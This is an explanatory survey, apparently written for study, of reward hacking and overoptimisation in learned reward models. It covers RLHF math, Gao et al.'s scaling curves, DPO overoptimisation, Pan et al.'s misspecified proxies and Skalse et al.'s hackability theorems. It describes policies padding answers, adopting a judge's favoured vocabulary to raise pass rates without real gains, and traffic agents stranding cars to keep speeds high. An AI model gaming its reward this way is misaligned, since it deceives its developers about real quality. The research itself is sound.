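# Reward hacking in learned reward models: flawed rewards or strong optimisation?

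## What is reward hacking in a learned reward, and how is it explained?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system in training earns reward through behaviour that its designers would call bad. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score (the reward) and changes to score higher next time. Designers can write down the reward for chess, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a neatly folded shirt, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human judgement and use its scores as the reward. The system in training is called the policy, and it may be a language model, an image or video generator or a robot controller.

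The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which training raises. The true reward is what the designers want. Nobody can measure it in full, so experimenters substitute human judgement, a simulator's record, or a "gold" reward model that stands in for the human. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that is bad by the true reward. Policies also game hand-written rewards and program tests, where the fault may lie in the scoring rule or in a loophole of the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls the boundary between the two fuzzy. An engineer can at least read the rule that failed in those cases, whereas a learned reward's rule is spread over the weights of a neural network.

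### From comparisons to a score

The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is usually easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

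To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the scores of two items to the chance that a judge prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives GPT-4's answer 2.0 and the other answer 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82 that the annotator picks GPT-4's answer. Equal scores would give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices more probable. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice, which is 0.20 if the annotator picked GPT-4's answer. If the two scores were swapped, the probability of that choice would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and the training step would move the scores towards the correct order much more strongly. The reward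 model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes nothing, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This means a learned reward has no natural zero. It ranks answers against each other, but no particular value marks an answer as good enough.

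The South African example also shows how an error can enter the learned reward. The preferred answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, and one comparison is not enough to tell which of these qualities led to the preference. Thousands of comparisons can be enough, provided that short correct answers often beat long wrong ones in the data. But if the raters themselves favour long answers, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say they commonly do, more comparisons from the same raters will only reinforce the error.

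### From a score to a policy

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to maximise

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the policy gives every answer the same probability as before training, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the initial policy would rarely have produced. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. The objective has an exact optimum, the exponential tilt, which multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

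Another method, best-of-n, takes less compute and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The developer draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This also shifts the distribution of answers users get, so KL divergence from the initial policy is the usual measure of optimisation pressure for both methods. A smaller β, a longer training run and a larger n all raise the pressure.

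### A reward that pays for length

A simple model of a flawed reward appears in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). It splits the learned reward r into a true part q and a spurious part s, a feature that the preference data happened to reward:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

This example uses invented values for two answers, each with a quality q and a length s, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

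| Answer | Quality q | Length s | Proxy reward, α = 0.5 | Proxy reward, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Padded and half right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

At α = 0.5 the padded answer outscores the good one, and a policy optimised for this reward will produce longer, worse answers. At α = 0.8 the reward model still rewards length, but it ranks the two answers correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly states that maximising the proxy can lead to hacking when a bad output scores higher than the truly best one. Even the smaller error can stall training, though. If the initial policy's average proxy reward is 0.5, for example, the padded answer still scores above that average at 0.58, and the same analysis shows that training can stall near it before reaching anything better.

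A policy is overoptimised when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the true reward.

Reward hacking does not always lower the true reward. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a production system in which a language model judged the rationales that another system wrote. A revised prompt raised the rationales' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Most people would call this a hack even though the true reward stayed flat, but Skalse and colleagues' stricter formal definition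 requires a fall.

### Bad design or too much optimisation?

One explanation is that the reward is badly designed. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) state this most plainly in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, calling reward hacking "fundamentally a reward design problem rather than merely an optimization problem". They study models that generate video of robots carrying out tasks, and base their diagnosis on their own training runs with two general-purpose video reward models. They argue that such rewards are structurally incomplete because they omit important criteria, such as whether the robot completed the task, and combine scores in a way that lets visual quality make up for a failed task. This explanation suits their field unusually well, since most of its reward models came from general video generation and were not designed to judge robot tasks.

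The other explanation focuses on the strength of the optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is its founding study. They used a gold reward model in place of a human, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and optimised policies against those proxies. As the KL divergence from the initial policy increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. Because this treats KL divergence as a measure of optimisation pressure, the natural question is how far to optimise before stopping. Lambert goes further and calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF.

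The two sides disagree less about the mechanism of reward hacking than about what to fix. Both give some role to the reward and some to the optimisation. Li and colleagues accept that a stronger training algorithm may exploit an unreliable reward more effectively. Lambert calls the problem unavoidable because the reward is learned and therefore a soft signal, which is a fact about the reward. Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data reduced overoptimisation, and they attribute the downturn mostly to proxies that fail on outputs unlike their training data.

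### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues try to combine both explanations in what they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They attribute reward hacking to three interacting forces.

Compression happens when developers reduce a judgement that depends on many things, such as truth, tone and safety, to one number. Very different behaviours then receive the same score. In Wang and colleagues' example, a flawed evaluator may rate a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally highly. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, the reward does nothing to keep the policy producing valid proofs.

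The optimiser amplifies errors in the reward model. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a kind of answer that the reward model overrates can go from one in a thousand before training to the policy's normal behaviour afterwards. The optimiser does not need to represent the reward model's weakness for this to happen, because it only has to reinforce answers that score well.

Co-adaptation is a loop between the policy and its evaluator. Developers notice an exploit and retrain the reward model, the policy trains against the repaired version, and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues claim that this process often stabilises blind spots instead of removing them. The evidence they cite in their survey is milder. Wolf and colleagues studied repeated RLHF and found that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback can slow overoptimisation, though the gains shrink each round. Wahi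 distinguishes this loop from the simpler case in which the policy keeps changing but the evaluator does not. Gao and colleagues' experiments kept the evaluator fixed, so they provide no evidence about co-adaptation.

Wang and colleagues' survey sorts published failures under the three forces, but it does not test the hypothesis by varying one force while holding the others constant. Nearly any failure will fit somewhere in this framework, so it provides useful terms for describing failures but rather weak evidence about their causes.

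They do make one claim specific enough to be disproved, that overoptimisation is a "structural guarantee" when one optimises a compressed objective. Wahi's objection seems decisive against this general form of the claim. A single number can preserve exactly the ranking a task needs, however much else it leaves out. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is then off, but the proxy still ranks all outputs correctly, so no amount of selection does any damage. Wahi's paper offers a framework and no new language-model experiments, but one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee.

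### Structural error, estimation error and pressure

Much of the argument conflates structural error, estimation error and optimisation pressure. A structural error is a reward error that more data of the same kind would not remove, such as a missing criterion, a bad rule for combining scores, or raters who like long answers. An estimation error comes from too little or noisy data and shrinks as the data grow. Optimisation pressure is how far training or selection moves the policy towards high proxy reward, and is not an error in the reward. Lambert gives a similar list (reward models that cannot fit the preferences, reward models that overfit, and faults in training the policy) and says that which of them produces the familiar failures is an open research question.

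The distinction matters here because the two camps have to some extent been studying different errors. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model supplied the labels and was also the true reward, so every label was right by construction. They acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and human intent is a further source of overoptimisation, which their set-up does not capture. Their curves therefore describe imperfect copies of the gold model, trained on limited data and often with a much smaller network. They don't show the effect of criteria that the gold model never applied, and missing criteria are what Li and colleagues complain of.

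Structural error and estimation error cannot always be clearly separated. Comparisons of answers from the initial policy contain few of the odd outputs that strong optimisation produces. Many more comparisons from that policy might barely improve the reward model, while a modest number from the trained policy could improve it a lot. Whether to call the resulting error structural or estimation error depends on what counts as data of the same kind.

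### Does the error exist, and does training reach it?

Whether an exploitable error exists depends only on the proxy and true rewards. There is one if, among all possible outputs, a bad output has a higher proxy reward than the output that is best by the true reward. Where the policy starts and how hard the optimiser searches also affect whether training reaches that bad output. Wahi draws a related distinction between the behaviours a method could represent and those a particular optimiser finds.

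Best-of-n makes the difference easy to calculate. If padded answers get the highest proxy reward and the initial policy writes one in every thousand attempts, the chance of selecting a padded answer is about 1% with n = 10 and about 63% with n = 1,000. The reward model is the same in both cases. If the initial policy instead pads one answer in five, ten draws produce a padded winner about 89% of the time, so keeping optimisation pressure low would help little. Wahi stresses this possibility that an exploit can be close to the initial policy, in contrast to the common picture in which reward models fail only far from it.

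An observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone which explanation applies. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, shows this with a hand-written reward in a small grid world, where a one-line edit rewards the agent for ending in a pit. With a reward of +20, an exact calculation confirms that ending in the pit is optimal, and the trained agent ended there in all ten runs. With a reward of +5, which is below the threshold of 7.774 at which pit-seeking becomes optimal, the agent also went for the pit, but only because the optimisation was too weak to get past a shortcut. The two agents look identical from outside, and *Q-Learning Lab* at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

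An experiment can separate the possible explanations if it changes one thing at a time. One version keeps the optimiser and the amount of training fixed and substitutes a faithful reward, such as the gold model itself or a simulator's record of success. If the bad behaviour persists, the fault lies in the training and the behaviour was not reward hacking. If it disappears, the reward's error was necessary for it. This second result is not very informative, because a policy that successfully maximises the true reward cannot be hacking it. A more informative version repairs one part of the reward at the same optimisation pressure. Adding a missing criterion tests for a structural error, and doubling the number of comparisons tests for an estimation error.

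The next experiment keeps the flawed reward and runs the same optimiser at several levels of pressure. If the true reward rises and later falls, training reached the damaging errors only after some real progress, and stopping earlier would have helped. If it falls from the first steps, the errors were close to the initial policy, and weaker optimisation would only have reduced the harm. The optimiser has to stay the same because equal KL divergence under two methods does not mean equal pressure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation.

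## What happens as optimisation gets stronger?

The main evidence for the pressure explanation comes from experiments that optimise increasingly hard against a fixed, flawed reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the first detailed curve of this kind, which shows the gold score rising and then falling. Later studies have mostly examined where else this curve appears and what moves its peak.

### Replacing the human with a gold model

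Drawing such a curve takes a huge number of judgements of the true reward. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a gold model instead, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for validation, and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They scaled the gold scores so that the initial policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

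One of their prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top answer was about a tornado. It had a far higher proxy reward than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but a gold score of −0.34. By n = 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

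Results for individual prompts are this erratic, and only the average over many prompts gives a smooth curve. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, which is the wrong way round for this riddle. This error doesn't matter when measuring how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but it shows that a higher gold score doesn't always mean a better answer.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

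Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n they calculate this divergence with a formula that was already standard:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by giving every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1 by its proxy reward, so that one random draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since that average is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, this gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds only about 2.3.

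This derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With ten draws, best-of-n returns the good output 1,023 times out of 1,024. The true KL divergence is 0.69, but the formula gives 1.40. More draws widen the gap, because the formula's value keeps rising while the true divergence cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69), its value when the policy always returns the good output.

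The formula is usually accurate for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that it is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no single output has a probability above δ. With n = 1,000 and no answer likelier than one in a hundred million, the error is below 0.02. A one-word answer can easily be likelier than that. Even then, the error only changes the spacing of points along the horizontal axis. The formula always increases with n, so a gold score that rises and falls along this axis also rises and falls as n grows.

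### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the original) come from fitting the curve to the data separately for each method. They are unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty. In the best-of-n formula, a is the gold score gained per unit of d at the start, and b sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain.

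They also suggest a cause for each constant. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any increase in proxy reward is then real improvement and half is noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. Such noise can explain why a is smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, but not the downturn. They attribute b mostly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar outputs.

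The fitted values of a and b vary with the reward model, so the table uses invented ones. It keeps a at 1 and shows the best-of-n curve for two values of b.

| Draws n | KL | Gold score, b = 0.25 | Gold score, b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The curve peaks at d = a/2b. For a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 and about 150 draws. The first ten draws already achieve over 80% of the possible gain, and the peak is so broad that going to 1,000 draws loses almost none of it. A third of the gain is lost by 60,000 draws, and all of it would be lost at a KL of 16, which takes about 24 million draws. Lowering b by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter and moves it to about 1,400 draws.

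The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently because log d grows more slowly than d. The gold score returns to zero when the KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. The formula implies an infinite slope at d = 0, where Gao and colleagues say it probably does not hold.

They found both formulas by trial and error, which would normally be a reason to doubt them. The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is that they chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

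### What moves the peak

Larger reward models produced higher and later peaks. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, both constants of the best-of-n curve, *a* and *b*, varied smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every reward model, and only *b* changed, shrinking as the models grew.

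More data helped too, though Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. We would expect these results if the reward model's flaws came from estimation error.

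They also derive what should happen if developers retrain the reward model on fresh data during training. If the constants stay the same and distances measured by d add up across rounds, splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. This is only a calculation from the fitted curve, but it agrees with the shrinking gains that Wolf and colleagues observed in repeated RLHF.

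In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty increased the proxy reward the policy earned at a given KL, but not the gold reward. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same gold curve, much as ending the run sooner would have done. This counts against trying to solve reward hacking by restraining the optimiser, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

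Policy size mattered surprisingly little. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, the evidence is limited because only two policy sizes were compared.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

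In these reinforcement learning runs, the policy kept producing new answers for the proxy to score. This loop could explain the downturn, since it keeps giving the reward model unfamiliar answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested methods without this loop, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

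DPO reverses the exponential tilt to write the reward in terms of the policy. The reward equals β × log(new probability / initial probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. DPO replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry loss with this expression. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, and the policy contains its own implicit reward model.

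Rafailov and colleagues trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the win rate served as a stand-in for the true reward. All three methods produced the familiar pattern in which the win rate first rises with KL and then falls. When β allowed the policy to move far from the starting model, the policy often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

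The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. The hump is therefore much better established than its exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Their simplest example has three possible answers. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. If the first two start out equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. A policy can therefore minimise the loss by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each of them 0.5% and the unjudged answer 99%. In a small artificial task, all three methods ended up giving substantial probability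 to sequences outside the data.

Length accounts for some but not all of the exploitation. DPO is known to exaggerate a preference for long answers, but the model still overoptimised with a correction for length.

This study is strong evidence that the hump isn't specific to reinforcement learning. But its measure of true reward is less clean than a gold model, because humans supplied the preferences and GPT-4 judged the results. Some of the decline could therefore reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the human raters.

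### More capable agents

In these DPO experiments, larger models overoptimised less. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly did so. A stronger model might be better at exploiting its reward, but under DPO a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models had already been more resistant to overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

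*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) kept the reward fixed and found the opposite effect. The researchers trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to a Covid outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They designed all nine proxy rewards by hand, so the study did not test learned reward models directly. For each proxy, they varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some settings they also varied the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

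The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In one task, where cars had to merge onto a highway, the designers wanted short commutes but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped some cars on the ramp so that they never merged, which kept highway traffic fast but left those passengers stuck. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, so testing only smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions and found them for four of the five failing proxies.

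Checking whether the proxy and true rewards usually agree would not have helped much either, because the two were strongly and positively correlated in most of the cases examined, even for agents that were exploiting the proxy.

One of the four proxies that didn't fail rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which raised the proxy reward, and they also scored more points simply by passing checkpoints.

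Sorted by the kind of flaw, their results look like this:

| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right criteria, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different or missing criteria | 4 | 3 |
| Right criterion, measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 |

Nine proxies are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern suggests that wrong weights are less dangerous than wrong criteria. Wrong weights can still cause harm, as with another Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Pan and colleagues list it among the four that did not fail, yet with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell. Whether a proxy counts as safe therefore depends partly on which form of optimisation pressure the experimenter increases.

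Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation in one study, reduced it in another and increased it in a third. These results are probably compatible. Pan and colleagues' agents learned their tasks from scratch, and a small network may be unable to learn the exploit. Gao's policies were pretrained language models, which could already write almost any answer, good or bad.

### How much improvement can the data support?

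Gao and colleagues had left open how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for it. Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large stock of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the sets of suitable answers for different prompts overlap. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K. The gain over the initial policy, which knows nothing about the rewards, then has a ceiling:

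gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum.

Answers from the initial policy have an average gain of zero and a standard deviation of at most σ. If another policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is at most K, a standard inequality limits its average gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the average gain is at most σ√(2K).

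The second half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the current prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one gives an average gain of zero. The policy can't do better than pick the best suitable answer in the data. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

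Both halves hold for any method of using the data, even when the annotators' choices are noisy. Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer with M comparisons can come close to the ceiling by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which gives a complete ranking of them. For example, 1,000 comparisons are enough to rank 44 answers. When both the budget and the data are large, picking from such a ranking comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

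Suppose σ = 1 and p = 1, and K is large enough not to matter. With 1,000 comparisons, the ceiling is √(2 log 2,001), or about 3.9 standard deviations. With 1,000,000, it is about 5.4, only 38% higher. The budget worth using rises from about 7.6 to 14.5, which for best-of-n means an increase from roughly 5,400 draws to 5.4 million. Overlap between prompts matters as much as data, because p and M enter the formula only as a product. If p is 0.01 instead of 1, the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons drops to about 2.5.

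These ceilings are for an ideal learner, and real reward models can fall far short of them. At 1,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models still did little better than guessing.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192, and checked how well a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) fitted these peaks. With noiseless labels, this curve accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the peaks (its R²). For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √M accounted for only 80% and a straight line in M for 57%. The results were much the same when they reweighted the answers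 by the exponential tilt instead of using best-of-n.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. With noiseless labels, the tests favoured it for the two larger proxies, but for the smallest, log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0% against 99.2%. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of data, so they are hard to distinguish with only ten measurements. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit dropped to around 95 or 96%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. Returns to data seem to diminish roughly logarithmically, but the exact formula is less certain.

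The set-up also doesn't separate the benefit of more data from the benefit of more varied prompts. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Aouad and colleagues chose the best n using the gold score, which no developer has. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training for later work.

The theorem also doesn't predict the downturn. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the ceiling stops rising, but it does not fall. The proxy in the theorem's construction is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the data. Its expected reward therefore always equals the expected gold reward, so stronger optimisation may not help, but on average it does no harm. Too little data explains a plateau, but a decline also requires the reward model to produce poor estimates for answers that the data do not settle,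 for instance by scoring an unfamiliar answer as excellent when the best estimate would be average.

### Why the curves cannot rank the two causes

These studies show that more optimisation can lower the true reward even when the reward model stays the same. Anyone who attributes reward hacking only to poor reward design has to explain why the same flawed reward is useful under weaker optimisation and harmful under stronger optimisation.

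But the curves also depend on the reward model. In the table of best-of-n curves, the gain at 60,000 draws is a third below its peak when b is 0.25, but only 7% below when b is 0.20. The optimisation pressure is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the reward model. The true reward also doesn't have to rise and then fall. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection among sampled answers, in which it may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and recover later, depending on how the proxy's errors line up with the answers that selection favours.

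Gao et al. and Aouad et al. varied the optimisation pressure, the amount of data and the size of the reward model. Both took their labels from the gold model, so the labels weren't missing any criterion. Rafailov et al. compared three training methods on one kind of human preference data. None of these experiments added a missing criterion to the reward and repeated the run at the same pressure, so they can't measure the effect of that change.

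Pan and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the flaw from the effect of stronger optimisation, because they tried several different flaws in a single traffic simulator. Larger networks did no damage when the proxy penalised acceleration too lightly, but they did when it penalised lane changes too lightly, replaced commute time with speed, or measured speed only near the merge. However, every proxy was flawed, and all of them were written by hand.

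## Is every imperfect reward exploitable?

Several mathematical results support the structural explanation less strongly than they seem to. Most of the proofs are sound, but they don't show that any imperfect reward leaves room for exploitation however carefully developers train the policy, although they are often read that way. One of them also assumes from the start that optimisation is effective.

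### A robot that cleans three rooms

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare rewards by how they rank policies. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy in the set under consideration has higher expected proxy reward than another but lower expected true reward. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable. Two policies that tie under either reward do not make the rewards hackable.

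Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three equally, so the true reward is 1 per clean room. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the true rewards are 1 and 2.

Now suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but none for the kitchen. Any two-room plan includes the attic or the bedroom, so it scores at least 1, and no one-room plan scores more than 1. Cleaning all three rooms scores 2, the maximum. The proxy still leaves out a criterion, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

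Wrong weights can be harmless too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable, because the two least valuable rooms together are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true reward 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone, which is the wrong order.

### Why randomness removes almost every safe proxy

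The robot in this example follows one of eight fixed plans. Suppose it can also randomise, and adopts a policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, this policy scores 0.9 and cleaning only the attic scores 1, but their true rewards are 1.9 and 1. The proxy that was unhackable for the eight fixed plans therefore becomes hackable once the robot can randomise.

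Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens to nearly every proxy. Their theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same expected reward.

The theorem holds because expected reward is linear. In the cleaning example, it is the sum of each room's reward times the probability that the robot cleans the room. Each reward therefore has a fixed direction of steepest increase, which is (1, 1, 1) for the true reward and (1, 1, 0) for the proxy. When two directions differ, some change of policy increases one reward and decreases the other. For example, the robot could clean the attic 10 percentage points less often and the kitchen 20 points more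 often, which lowers the proxy reward by 0.1 and raises the true reward by 0.1. In an open set, a small enough version of this change is always possible. No such change exists if the directions are the same, which makes the rewards equivalent. Nor does one exist if either reward has no direction of increase, which makes that reward trivial.

In longer tasks, an action also affects which states the policy reaches later, so the proof replaces the probabilities with visit counts. These are the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward is linear in these counts. The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

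The theorem doesn't strictly cover large language models. Even a trillion-parameter network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts, so the policies it can represent do not fill an open set. The conclusion probably still holds, because the same argument works for small changes to the network's weights. Wherever the gradients of the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small change to the weights raises one and lowers the other.

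### Finite policy sets and learned world models

Skalse and colleagues also state a more hopeful theorem that, for finite policy sets, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line.

The smallest counterexample to the original version has only two policies. Any non-trivial proxy either ranks them as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent, or reverses them, which makes it hackable. With three policies that are not on a line, if the true ranking is A, B, C, a proxy can also rank A first and let B and C tie, which loses a distinction but reverses nothing. The proof constructs such a proxy by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite and stopping when the first pair of policies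 ties. If the policies are on a line, all the pairs tie at once, so the resulting proxy is trivial.

The correction is minor, as the paper says. Both versions of the theorem are of limited use to developers, because even if a safe proxy exists, training on human comparisons may not find it.

The paper is mainly about world models, learned simulators that predict how an environment responds to actions. A policy trained inside one can go wrong even if the reward is correct. By analogy with hackable rewards, the paper calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment.

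The proof for rewards does not carry over directly, because expected reward is not linear in the probabilities that a world model predicts. The new proof compares the gradients of expected reward under the model and in the real environment. If these point in different directions for some policy, a small change to that policy can raise expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. If they always point the same way, the model and the environment rank all policies identically. On any policy set that contains an open set, a world model is therefore exploitable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the real environment. The theorem about rewards follows as a special case.

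The paper finds no matching guarantee for finite policy sets, but its counterexample is less alarming than that suggests. In it, one policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and a third earns it in only one of two states. Every possible world model ranks all three correctly, so no safe but non-equivalent model exists in this example.

A further result deals with the size of the error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's probability for any possible next event is off by at most δ. Then the model and the real environment cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each, as long as the planning horizon is at most

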